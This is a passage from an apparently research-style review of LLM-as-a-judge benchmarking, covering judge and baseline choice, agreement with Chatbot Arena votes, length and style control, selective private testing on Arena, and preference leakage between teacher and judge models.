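Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the toxicity and sentiment of about 500 sentences each, with three prompts and four rating scales. They converted all the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. Changing only the original scale shifted a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, mostly because judges rated too high on a scale from −3 to 3. No model was consistently best. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 came first in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale and ninth in two others.

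They also had the judges mark 600 answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect. Accuracy was about the same with every prompt, but the type of error changed. Wrong answers that a judge accepted made up 81.3% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed accuracy by only 0.1 points on average, but the judges could see the correct answers, so they had little to work out. A judge that has to decide which of two programs works might benefit more from reasoning.

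Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had judges score four answers per question from 1 to 10, with one answer known to be the best. GPT-5.4 gave the best answer the top score 71.7% of the time. Adding one sentence about what to look for, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, raised this to 74.7%. Averaging eight scores per answer instead raised it to 81.5%, and making both changes raised it to 83.6%.

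Much of the gain from averaging may come from breaking ties. The test counts a tie for first place as an error, and averaging cut such ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. Pairwise benchmarks would probably gain less, since they count a tie as half a win and already average over hundreds of prompts.

The best evidence on how instructions affect pairwise verdicts is older. *JuStRank* (2024) compares four ways to prompt a judge, one of them pairwise. In the AlpacaEval experiment with twenty baselines, GPT-4 Turbo became less sensitive to the order of the answers when it had to explain its reasoning, but its verdicts became less transitive. Han and Kim's study can't show how reasoning effort affects verdicts, because each judge ran at only one setting.

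### Comparing the effects of the judge and the baseline

Don-Yehiya and colleagues changed both the judge and the baseline on Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0, so their data allow a direct comparison of the two effects. The table gives Kendall correlations with Chatbot Arena's ranking of the same 22 chatbots.

| Judge | Round robin | Best baseline | Worst baseline | Difference between baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
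| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.581 | 0.371 | 0.210 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.562 | 0.371 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.505 | 0.276 | 0.229 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.505 | 0.200 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.410 | 0.229 | 0.181 |

Replacing the worst judge with the best raises the round-robin correlation from 0.333 to 0.514, a gain of 0.181. (The paper's text misprints the gain as 1.81.) Replacing the worst baseline with the best raises the correlation by between 0.181 and 0.305, depending on the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters as much as the judge, and often more.

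That conclusion depends on which judges and baselines they tried. They used 22 baselines, including the strongest and weakest chatbots available, but only five judges, four of which they had picked for their high performance. A range tends to grow with the number of options, so comparing ranges exaggerates the effect of the baseline relative to that of the judge. The standard deviation is a fairer measure, and it is 0.057 across the 22 baselines with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and about 0.07 across the five judges. A typical change of judge therefore matters slightly more than a typical change of baseline. Han and Kim's results, with Kendall correlations from 0.167 to 0.889, suggest that a worse set of judges would widen the gap.

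The judge and the baseline also seem to affect accuracy independently, because a bad baseline reduced accuracy by a similar amount with good and poor judges. A developer with a good judge can therefore still lose a lot of accuracy by choosing o3 as the baseline. A bad baseline is also easier to avoid, because ten prompts are enough to identify it, while identifying a bad judge requires human votes or some other reference.

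### Panels of judges

Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. For example, if three judges are each right on 75% of prompts and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right on 84%, but if they always make the same errors, it is still right on 75%.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. If the errors of n equally good judges have an average correlation of r, averaging their scores reduces noise as much as this number of independent judges would:

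n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about 2 independent judges. As the number of judges grows, this figure approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) report that asking one model repeatedly also adds little when the errors are correlated.

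Han and Kim measured how often judges from three companies all disagreed with the voter. In 15.8% of the 2,351 battles where Haiku, GPT-6 Luna and Flash-Lite each picked a winner, all three picked the answer the voter had rejected. If their disagreements with the voter were independent, the figure would be 3.5%. Some of the excess comes from voters who picked the worse answer, since three good judges would all disagree with them.

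Combining judges has had mixed results for whole rankings. Li and colleagues' pair of judges matched voters slightly better than either judge alone. Han and Kim's panel of five reached a Kendall correlation of 0.778, below the 0.889 of its two best members. But the panel did much better than the worst judge, and a developer without human votes wouldn't know which judges were best.

Checking whether two judges agree can also help expose a bad one. Among the 23 pairs of chatbots on which voters had a clear preference, GPT-6 Luna gave a statistically significant verdict on 14 and was right on 7 of them. When Han and Kim kept only the verdicts that Haiku shared, 7 of the remaining 8 were right, but 15 pairs were left without a verdict. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were right on 22, so comparing them couldn't reveal the one error they shared.

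Instead of giving every judge an equal vote, *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model with a number for each judge's reliability. In simplified form, the chance that judge k prefers chatbot A to chatbot B is

1 / (1 + e^(−c(a − b)))

where a and b are the chatbots' strengths and c is the judge's reliability. A judge that picks at random has a c of 0 and doesn't affect the ranking. The method estimates c from the verdicts alone, without human votes. That makes it cheap, but judges that share a bias would support one another's verdicts and could appear reliable.

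### Replacing a retired judge

Companies withdraw old models, so a leaderboard that depends on a commercial judge will eventually need a new one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends scoring a fixed set of examples with both judges before using the new one, and distinguishes three outcomes:

- If all the scores have moved up or down together, the developer can convert the old scores.
- If some examples have changed places, no conversion can recover the new order, and the developer has to score the old answers again.
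- If the new judge can no longer tell the examples apart, the developer should withhold its scores.

Converting win rates from one judge to another can be unreliable even when both judges rank the chatbots in the same order. In the AlpacaEval table, switching the judge from GPT-4 Turbo to Mistral Large would widen the gap between Mistral Large and the older GPT-4 from 2.5 points to 11.2, and shrink the gap between Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large from 7.7 points to 2.0. A simple formula fitted to some of these chatbots would predict the others' win rates poorly.

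A newer or larger judge isn't always better. Yang and colleagues tested MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7 as judges and found no reliable gain from one to the next. Among Qwen3 judges, only the increase from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a clear gain.

*EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on workplace tasks, advises against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard, because stronger judges tend to be stricter. Capable judges agreed on which agents were near the top and bottom but were less consistent about those in the middle. The judges gave absolute scores, but a pairwise leaderboard has the same problem if it adds new chatbots with a new judge and keeps the old win rates for the rest.

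Scoring everything again with the new judge avoids the problem, provided the developers have kept the answers. Rescoring a leaderboard of 50 chatbots would cost about $1,000 at the $20 per model that Li and colleagues reported in 2024. Developers can put off rescoring by using an open-weight judge, since anyone can store a copy and keep running the same version.

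## Comparisons with human preference votes

Developers usually defend an automated benchmark by citing its correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking. For length-controlled AlpacaEval, published Spearman correlations range from 0.75 to 0.98. The studies used the same prompts and judge, so most of the difference comes from which chatbots they compared and which version of the human ranking they chose.

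### Reported correlations with Chatbot Arena

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared several benchmarks with Arena's rankings of April 2025. The table shows the resulting Spearman correlations alongside those from three earlier papers. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto throughout.

| Study | Human ranking | Chatbots | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard-Auto | Arena-Hard-Auto, style-controlled | MT-Bench |
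|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | All prompts, early 2024 | 38 | 0.94 | 0.98 | – | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | English prompts, April 2024 | 20 | – | 0.919 | 0.932 | – | 0.899 |
| Li and colleagues | Hard English prompts, 2024 | 20 | – | – | 0.967 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | Hard English prompts with style control, 2024 | 20 | – | 0.881 | 0.949 | 0.986 | 0.907 |
| Xu and colleagues | All prompts with style control, September 2024 | 20 | 0.814 | 0.950 | – | – | – |
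| Liu and colleagues | All prompts, April 2025 | 23 | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.936 | 0.857 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | All prompts with style control, April 2025 | 23 | 0.761 | 0.746 | 0.905 | 0.882 | – |

Li and colleagues report the highest value, 0.986, in their abstract. It comes from comparing style-controlled scores with style-controlled votes on hard English prompts. The value 0.932 is more relevant for predicting a chatbot's place in the general English ranking from an ordinary Arena-Hard-Auto score.

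### How the choice of chatbots changes the figure

Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.98 with Arena in its own paper and 0.919 in the Arena-Hard-Auto paper, although both teams used Arena data from the first months of 2024. Dubois and colleagues included all 38 chatbots that appeared on both leaderboards. Li and colleagues included only the 20 that Arena's voters ranked highest, and strong chatbots are harder to rank than a mixture of strong and weak ones.

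The scores that Liu and colleagues report for each chatbot show how large this effect can be. Arena-Hard-Auto's correlation with the style-controlled ranking is 0.905 across all 23 chatbots, but only 0.34 among the ten that voters ranked highest. Voters put Gemini 1.5 Flash ninth of those ten and Qwen2.5 72B tenth, while the benchmark put them third and fourth. Among the other 13, the correlation is 0.86. Most of the 0.905 therefore comes from telling strong chatbots from weak ones, which is of little use to a developer choosing between two leading models.

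Small samples also make the figures imprecise. By a standard approximation, a Spearman correlation of 0.919 across 20 chatbots has a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.97. The interval for Arena-Hard-Auto's 0.932 is 0.82 to 0.97, so the gap between the two benchmarks in April 2024 does not by itself show that either one agrees better with human votes.

### How prompts and style change the figure

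Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard-Auto's ranking with rankings based on different sets of human votes. The correlation was 0.932 for votes on all English prompts and 0.967 for votes on hard English prompts only. It was presumably higher for hard prompts because Arena-Hard-Auto's own prompts are hard ones from the same site.

When the researchers adjusted the votes for style but left the benchmark's scores alone, the correlation fell back to 0.949, because the judge still rewarded length and markdown after their effect had been removed from the human ranking. Adjusting both the votes and the scores gave 0.986. The unadjusted benchmark ranked 14 of 190 pairs of chatbots differently from the adjusted votes, and the adjusted benchmark ranked 6 differently.

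Length-controlled AlpacaEval's agreement with human votes instead fell, from 0.919 on all English prompts to 0.881 on hard prompts with style control. Its prompts are more general, so a ranking based only on hard prompts is a less suitable comparison. Each benchmark agrees best with votes on prompts like its own, so a paper that reports only one human ranking can make one benchmark look better than another even if its calculations are correct.

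Style also explains much of the gap between the two 2024 figures for raw AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues got 0.94 when they compared raw win rates with ordinary votes. Part of that agreement arose because voters and the judge both tend to favour longer answers. Xu and colleagues got 0.814 when they compared the win rates with votes that Arena had already adjusted for style, which removed the shared preference from the votes but not from the win rates.

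### The gain from length control

Dubois and colleagues report that length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 chatbots, that reduces the typical distance between a chatbot's AlpacaEval and Arena ranks from 3.8 places to 2.2. Proprietary models, which often gave shorter answers, rose the most, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 20 places. Open models that developers had trained further on preferences fell the most. The researchers think these models may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

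The evidence that this gain is real is suggestive but not strong. A bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The same test comparing length-controlled AlpacaEval with MT-Bench gave 0.06.

In two later comparisons, length control had opposite effects on the correlation with human votes. In the September 2024 data that Xu and colleagues used, it raised the correlation from 0.814 to 0.950. In April 2025, it lowered the correlation by 0.015 with the style-controlled ranking and by 0.024 with the ordinary one. For example, voters ranked Llama 3.1 405B 22nd and Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, 74th. The raw win rates put the two in the same order, but length control put Gemma above Llama, which is 45 times as large.

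Arena-Hard-Auto's style control also did worse on the 2025 data. It lowered the benchmark's correlation even with the style-controlled votes, from 0.905 to 0.882. One of the largest changes was to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Voters and the unadjusted benchmark both ranked it eighth of the 23 chatbots, but style control raised its score from 72.1 to 81.8 and moved it to second. That would fit the earlier finding that this adjustment can overcorrect for length. With 23 chatbots, though, a few such cases are enough to reverse the result, so neither the gain in 2024 nor the loss in 2025 settles whether these corrections generally bring a ranking closer to voters' preferences.

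### High correlations without a preference judge

A benchmark can correlate strongly with human votes without measuring preferences. Liu and colleagues included IFEval, which has no LLM judge or baseline and uses a program to check whether answers to 541 prompts obey specific instructions. Its correlation with the style-controlled ranking was 0.919, higher than that of Arena-Hard-Auto or AlpacaEval, with or without their adjustments. Its correlation with the ordinary ranking was 0.893, below Arena-Hard-Auto's 0.936.

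In the AlignEval benchmark, a chatbot judges 2,671 pairs of answers by other models and is scored on how often it agrees with a strong model's verdicts. Its own answers are not evaluated. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the verdicts, the ranking of 23 chatbots had a correlation of 0.885 with the style-controlled human votes. Better chatbots tend to be better at judging, following instructions and most other things, so almost any reasonable test will put chatbots of such different ability in roughly the right order.

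A correlation of 0.9 with human votes is weaker support for a judge than it seems. Averaging a chatbot's rank on Arena-Hard-Auto with its rank on IFEval raised the correlation to 0.946, which suggests that each test contains some information about voters' preferences that the other lacks. Adding IFEval incurs no extra judge fees.

### Separability and confidence agreement

A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores and does not account for how certain that order is, so Li and colleagues proposed three additional measures.

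Separability, the share of pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals, needs no human votes and so doesn't depend on whether the benchmark's order is right.

Confidence agreement compares the benchmark with the votes by averaging a score over pairs of chatbots. A pair scores 1 if the benchmark and Arena both separate the two chatbots and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either one doesn't separate them.

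| Benchmark, April 2024 | Spearman | Separability | Confidence agreement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.932 | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.069 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.919 | 83.2% | 82.5% | 0.11 |
| MT-Bench | 0.899 | 22.6% | 26.6% | 0.09 |

MT-Bench's Spearman correlation is only slightly lower than those of the other two benchmarks. But its scores are so close together, relative to their uncertainty, that it separates fewer than a quarter of the pairs. The correlation can still be high because most of the uncertain pairs are close in rank, and swapping them adds little to the squared differences in rank. A developer comparing two particular chatbots would usually get no clear answer from MT-Bench.

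MT-Bench's confidence agreement of 26.6% is apparently low because it separated few pairs, not because it contradicted the voters. The published values can't be averages over all 190 pairs, because Arena-Hard-Auto's 90.9% is higher than the share of pairs it separates. They probably cover only the 163 pairs (85.8%) that the votes separate. If so, 26.6% corresponds to about 43 pairs, which is also the number that MT-Bench separated, so it apparently agreed with the votes on nearly all of them.

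The Brier score penalizes a wrong ranking less when the benchmark was less certain of it. For each pair, the benchmark's data imply a probability that one chatbot ranks above the other. If that probability is 0.9 and the voters agree, the error is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. If the voters disagree, it is 0.81. The score is the average error, so lower is better, and a benchmark that always gave 0.5 would score 0.25. MT-Bench does better than AlpacaEval because its probabilities are closer to 0.5 when it ranks a pair wrongly. MT-Bench provides too little information, which more or harder questions could fix.

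Separability and confidence agreement also depend on how a team computes the intervals. Arena-Hard-Auto's are probably too narrow, which raises its separability.

### Lower agreement for newer chatbots

The correlations above mostly concern chatbots from 2023 and 2024. Agreement with voters was much lower for the 22 newer chatbots that Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked with Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation with Arena's ranking of 11 September 2025 averaged 0.480 over all baselines, compared with 0.80 for the first version of the benchmark in April 2024. The share of chatbot pairs ordered differently from Arena rose from 10% to about 26%.

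Using a single baseline can't explain this, because a full round robin with the same judge reached only 0.495. The other four judges showed the same pattern.

| Judge | Average over baselines | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.510 | 0.514 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.480 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.413 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.343 | 0.333 |

Several things changed between the two measurements, and no study has varied them one at a time.

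The newer group consists of contemporary models, which may be closer in quality than the 2024 group, which ranged from Vicuna 33B and Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo. Closeness can severely reduce a correlation. In the April 2025 data, for example, the correlation dropped from 0.905 to 0.34 among the top ten chatbots. Liu and colleagues give the same reason for finding lower correlations than the benchmarks' developers had reported.

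LLM judges can still rank newer chatbots in much the same order as voters do. Han and Kim used nine chatbots from 2025, some of which are also in the group of 22, and their two best judges had Kendall correlations of 0.889 with the voters. The judges' task was easier, though, because they read the same prompts and answers as the voters and most pairs of chatbots were fairly far apart. In 23 of the 33 pairs, voters favoured one chatbot by at least 60 to 40.

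The judges also changed, from GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 to five open models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their results to hold for commercial judges, but they didn't test any, including the Gemini judge that Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0 officially uses. The correlations in the table differ by almost 0.2 between judges, so a better judge might recover part of the loss.

The benchmark and human rankings may also differ because their prompts differ. A third of Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0's 750 prompts are for creative writing, compared with only 12% of prompts on LMArena's site in mid-2025, according to LMArena. The human ranking in this comparison covers all text prompts. A chatbot that is unusually good at creative writing could therefore rank higher on the benchmark than on the site, even if the judge and the voters agreed about every answer.

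The voters, or the way they vote, may also have changed. The scores that Liu and colleagues published, which use data from April 2025, give a Kendall correlation of 0.77 between the original Arena-Hard-Auto and the style-controlled ranking, close to the 0.80 of a year earlier. So a year of new votes had not by itself much reduced the benchmark's agreement with voters on a broad range of chatbots. But Arena introduced a new interface in May 2025, between that comparison and the one with 22 newer chatbots, so voting may still have changed between the two.

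I think this evidence favors the chatbots and the prompts over the voters as explanations, but it doesn't show which of those two matters more or rule out the judges. Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have released about 900,000 verdicts, so anyone could split them by type of prompt and compare the results for each type with Arena's ranking for that category.

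### Agreement on rankings and agreement on single votes

A correlation between rankings doesn't show how often a judge and a person prefer the same answer. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that the developers of *MT-Bench* measured this directly in 2023 and found that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. Developers still cite this figure to justify using a judge.

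Newer judges agree with Arena's voters much less often. Han and Kim report kappa values of 0.05 to 0.30. Kappa corrects for chance, so it can't be compared directly with percentage agreement, but their tie rates allow a rough conversion, assuming votes and verdicts split about evenly between the left and right answers. By this estimate, when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked a winner, it matched the voter about 70% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched about 69%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 64%, Claude Opus 5.5 63% and GPT-6 Luna 54%. Guessing would match 50%.

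These percentages don't prove that judges have become worse since 2023, because the people, prompts and chatbots were all different. Two good answers from 2025 may also be closer in quality than two from 2023. The newer figures exclude votes that expressed no preference. Ties and "both bad" votes made up about 27% of the remaining Arena votes when Han and Kim filtered them out.

Disagreement between people limits how often any judge can match individual votes. Suppose 70% of visitors would prefer answer A to answer B. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random visitor 70% of the time, while two random visitors agree with each other only 58% of the time. Cao and colleagues had seven people compare 23 pairs of answers, and any two of them agreed on the winner 62.1% of the time on average. LLM judges had disagreed on most of those pairs, so agreement between people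 is probably higher on ordinary pairs.

Han and Kim describe Arena's own analysis from September 2026, in which the voter agreed with the judges only 60.6% of the time even when all twelve chose the same answer. Either the judges share a preference that voters don't have, or many votes are close to random.

Han and Kim found some support for the second explanation. Their three inexpensive judges often all disagreed with a single voter, but there was only one pair of chatbots for which all three were wrong about which one voters preferred overall. All three also disagreed with a voter less often when voters clearly favoured one chatbot. A strong bias common to the judges should have remained after averaging over many votes.

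Human votes were also noisier than the best judges' verdicts. For 8 of the 23 clear pairs, reliably identifying the voters' favourite took 50 or 100 votes, whereas 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were usually enough. Much of a judge's disagreement with single votes may therefore come from noise in the votes, which averages out of the human ranking when there are enough of them.

A judge's ranking of chatbots isn't enough to show that its errors are harmless. Han and Kim simulated judges that disagreed with voters at random, as often as each real judge did. Every real judge's Kendall correlation fell within the range from these simulations, even though the real judges clearly favoured some companies' chatbots. With nine chatbots, the correlation is too coarse to distinguish bias from random error.

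### Style and accuracy in Arena's votes

Researchers usually compare LLM-judged win rates with Chatbot Arena's ranking because nothing else covers so many chatbots. By June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. That many votes make the sampling error small, but the ranking still depends on what the site's visitors prefer. Liu and colleagues use the ranking for lack of a better alternative and warn that the site's data collection is opaque and may be biased.

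Visitors' taste for long, formatted answers is one known influence. When LMArena adjusted for length and markdown in 2024, the ranking changed.

Accuracy is harder to adjust for, since voters often don't know the answers to the questions they ask. A judge that catches a factual error may correctly disagree with the voter, which would lower its correlation with ordinary votes. In 2026, Arena introduced a leaderboard that combines human preference with the factual accuracy of the answers.

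Xu and colleagues point out that human preferences may also be non-transitive. The votes might then not fit a single ranking, which would limit how closely any automated ranking could match them. In the April 2024 data, 14% of pairs were too close for the votes to separate, so even a perfect judge could have ordered some of them differently from Arena.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

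A chatbot's place on Arena can also depend on how its developer uses the site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few companies had tested many private versions of a model on Arena and published only the results they chose. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions inflates its score even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 identical versions, and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points on the Elo scale. The highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. New votes on the chosen version would correct this error, but they wouldn't remove any real advantage from having a style that better suits visitors' tastes.

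Singh and colleagues also argued that companies with more Arena data could train their models to do better on the site, and reported relative gains of up to 112% in an experiment. Arena replied that the experiment used Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, an LLM judge and no human labels, so it was not evidence about Chatbot Arena itself. Arena is right about what the experiment measured, but its reply is in some tension with the claim that Arena-Hard-Auto ranks chatbots almost exactly as Arena's voters do. Both can be true if the benchmark predicts votes well for ordinary chatbots but less well for one trained on the same kind of prompts.

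Another complaint was that the largest companies' models appeared in more battles. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience, and that the largest laboratories often have several of the best. More battles make a model's score more precise but don't directly raise it. The model's developer also gets more data from them if Arena shares the conversations.

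An automated benchmark's low correlation with Arena can have causes other than a flaw in the benchmark. If one company tunes its chatbot to Arena's visitors and another doesn't, the two chatbots' order on Arena may differ from their order on any independent test.

### Changes on the site in 2025

The human ranking also depends on how the site collects votes. LMArena analysed data from 17 April to 25 July 2025. On 27 May, it launched a new interface that let visitors continue a conversation after voting. The site draws two new chatbots for the next round and gives both the winning answer from the previous round as context. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new chatbot instead gets the previous answer from its own side.

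About 30% of votes on the new interface came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in later rounds when the previous answer came from another Gemini model, so a chatbot's score now depends partly on whose answers it continues. Scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto don't depend on this, and a judge that perfectly predicted votes on first answers would still produce a different ranking from the published one.

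The mix of prompts shifted as well, with more hard prompts and coding and less mathematics and creative writing. Some apparent shifts came from a change in the model that sorts prompts into categories. LMArena replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek-V3, which explains most of a steep fall in the share of instruction-following prompts. In a test against labels from four larger models, the old classifier found 49% of the hard prompts and the new one found 60%. A correlation with the "hard prompts" ranking therefore measures agreement with votes on the prompts that the classifier in use at the time labeled as hard.

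Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts are in English, while slightly more than half of the prompts on the new interface were in English and the rest were in over 100 other languages. Language seems to matter less than expected, since the same judges ranked best and worst when Han and Kim analysed English and non-English battles separately. Haiku's Kendall correlation was 0.944 in English and 0.889 in other languages.

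According to LMArena, visitors' preferences for length and formatting were fairly stable over the period. A sudden change of taste is therefore unlikely to explain the low correlations with newer chatbots, though visitors' other preferences, or the mix of people visiting, could have changed.

In July 2026, Arena added AutoEval, which gives new models an automatic rating until enough people have voted. Researchers who want to validate a judge against human preferences now have to exclude those ratings, or they may be comparing one automated score with another.

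## How developers and leaderboards have used the scores

Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and some train their models with those benchmarks in mind. Leaderboards, model reports and training papers provide evidence of both, but it is weaker than the evidence from the experiments described so far because several things usually change at once.

### AlpacaEval's leaderboard before and after length control

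Dubois and colleagues used length control to recalculate AlpacaEval's leaderboard of 19 March 2024. The table shows some of the results. The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters.

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | 20 |
| GPT-4 (no date given) | 1,365 | 23.6% | 38.1% | 8 |
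| Mistral Medium | 1,500 | 21.9% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| PairRM-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | −8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

The three models that fell 8 places are open models whose developers had used PairRM, a small model that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. All three gave longer answers than the baseline. Dubois and colleagues suspect that such models had exploited answer length, but say only that the changes are "consistent with the hypothesis".

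Rank changes alone can't prove that developers tuned their models to AlpacaEval. Length control lowers a wordy model's score regardless of why it is wordy, and preference training tends to lengthen answers even if the developer never looks at AlpacaEval. Rank changes also depend on how crowded that part of the leaderboard is. The two GPT-4 versions gained almost the same number of points, but one rose 20 places and the other 8. Guanaco 13B lost only half a point but fell more places than any of the PairRM models. The Snorkel model kept 30.0 of its 34.9 points, so by the correction's estimate, length accounted for a fairly small part of its score. Better evidence would be developers' records of how they chose between versions of a model, or human ratings of its answers before and after training.

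### Win rates as headline results

Papers on preference training soon adopted both benchmarks. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, which removes an incentive to write long answers. The abstract reports that a version of Gemma 2 9B trained this way had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and a win rate of 59.1% on Arena-Hard-Auto. The 9-billion-parameter model scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (55.0%) and Claude 3 Opus (40.5%).

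Voters on Chatbot Arena also preferred the new version, which ranked 25th, to the original Gemma, which ranked 36th. The training made the answers more popular with people, but apparently by less than the AlpacaEval score suggests.

Meng and colleagues also compared SimPO with eight other training methods. The table shows some of their results for Mistral 7B Instruct.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto |
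|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 21.0% |
| R-DPO | 27.3% | 24.5% | 16.1% |
| DPO | 26.8% | 24.9% | 16.3% |
| CPO | 23.8% | 28.8% | 22.6% |
| No further training | 17.1% | 14.7% | 12.6% |

CPO ranked eighth of ten, counting the untrained model, on length-controlled AlpacaEval and first on Arena-Hard-Auto, though its lead over SimPO on Arena-Hard-Auto is small enough to be chance. R-DPO, which has an explicit length term, ranked second on AlpacaEval and ninth on Arena-Hard-Auto. Papers that used only one of these benchmarks could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether CPO improves on R-DPO, depending on which they chose.

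Researchers still followed this pattern two years later. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) trains Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, uses the length-controlled win rate as its main measure, and compares its method with SimPO. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 as the judge and copies most of the scores for competing methods from the SimPO paper. Keeping the old judge and baseline makes this copying possible, but it also ties the comparison to the preferences of a 2023 model.

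In the copied scores, better preference labels raised Llama 3 8B's win rate about twice as much as switching from DPO to SimPO did. With the labels that Meng and colleagues first used, DPO scored 40.3% and SimPO 44.7%. With labels from a stronger reward model, DPO scored 48.2% and a reproduction of SimPO 51.9%, gains of 7 to 8 points. When a paper reports a high win rate, readers therefore need to know which model supplied the preferences.

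### Training data from a model like the judge

The evaluation becomes circular if the model that supplied the training data is also the judge. The trained model may learn the judge's preferred style along with anything useful, and both would raise its win rate. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

Researchers had three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, the "student", on each teacher's answers. They started from models without any earlier chat training so that the students wouldn't pick up other chatbots' habits. They compared the students in pairs on the prompts of AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard-Auto, with the three teachers as judges.

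In one AlpacaEval comparison, the GPT-4o judge gave GPT-4o's student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while the Gemini judge gave it 36.8%. The average of the two is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. Gemini's figure for its own student, 63.2%, is 16.9% above the corresponding average. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%. When the two students are of similar quality, the score roughly equals the difference between the judges' win rates in percentage points.

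The table shows the scores averaged over both benchmarks.

| Teachers, who are also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in every pair that includes Gemini and close to zero in the pair without it, so leakage is not inevitable when the same model is both teacher and judge. The score can't show which of two judges is biased, so the researchers had three people label 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against those labels, Gemini was the most biased toward its own students and Llama the least.

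For the GPT-4o and Gemini students based on Mistral, leakage fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the teachers as judges. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it fell to 2.8%. Part of the second drop may have occurred because weaker judges give noisier verdicts, which would shrink any difference between the judges.

How the student learns matters at least as much. The score was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between two existing answers and the students learned from those choices by DPO. Copying a teacher's answers passes on much more of its style than learning from its choices does. Results in papers like *SimPO*, where models learn from choices, are therefore probably less exposed than results in papers where models learn from a chatbot's own text.

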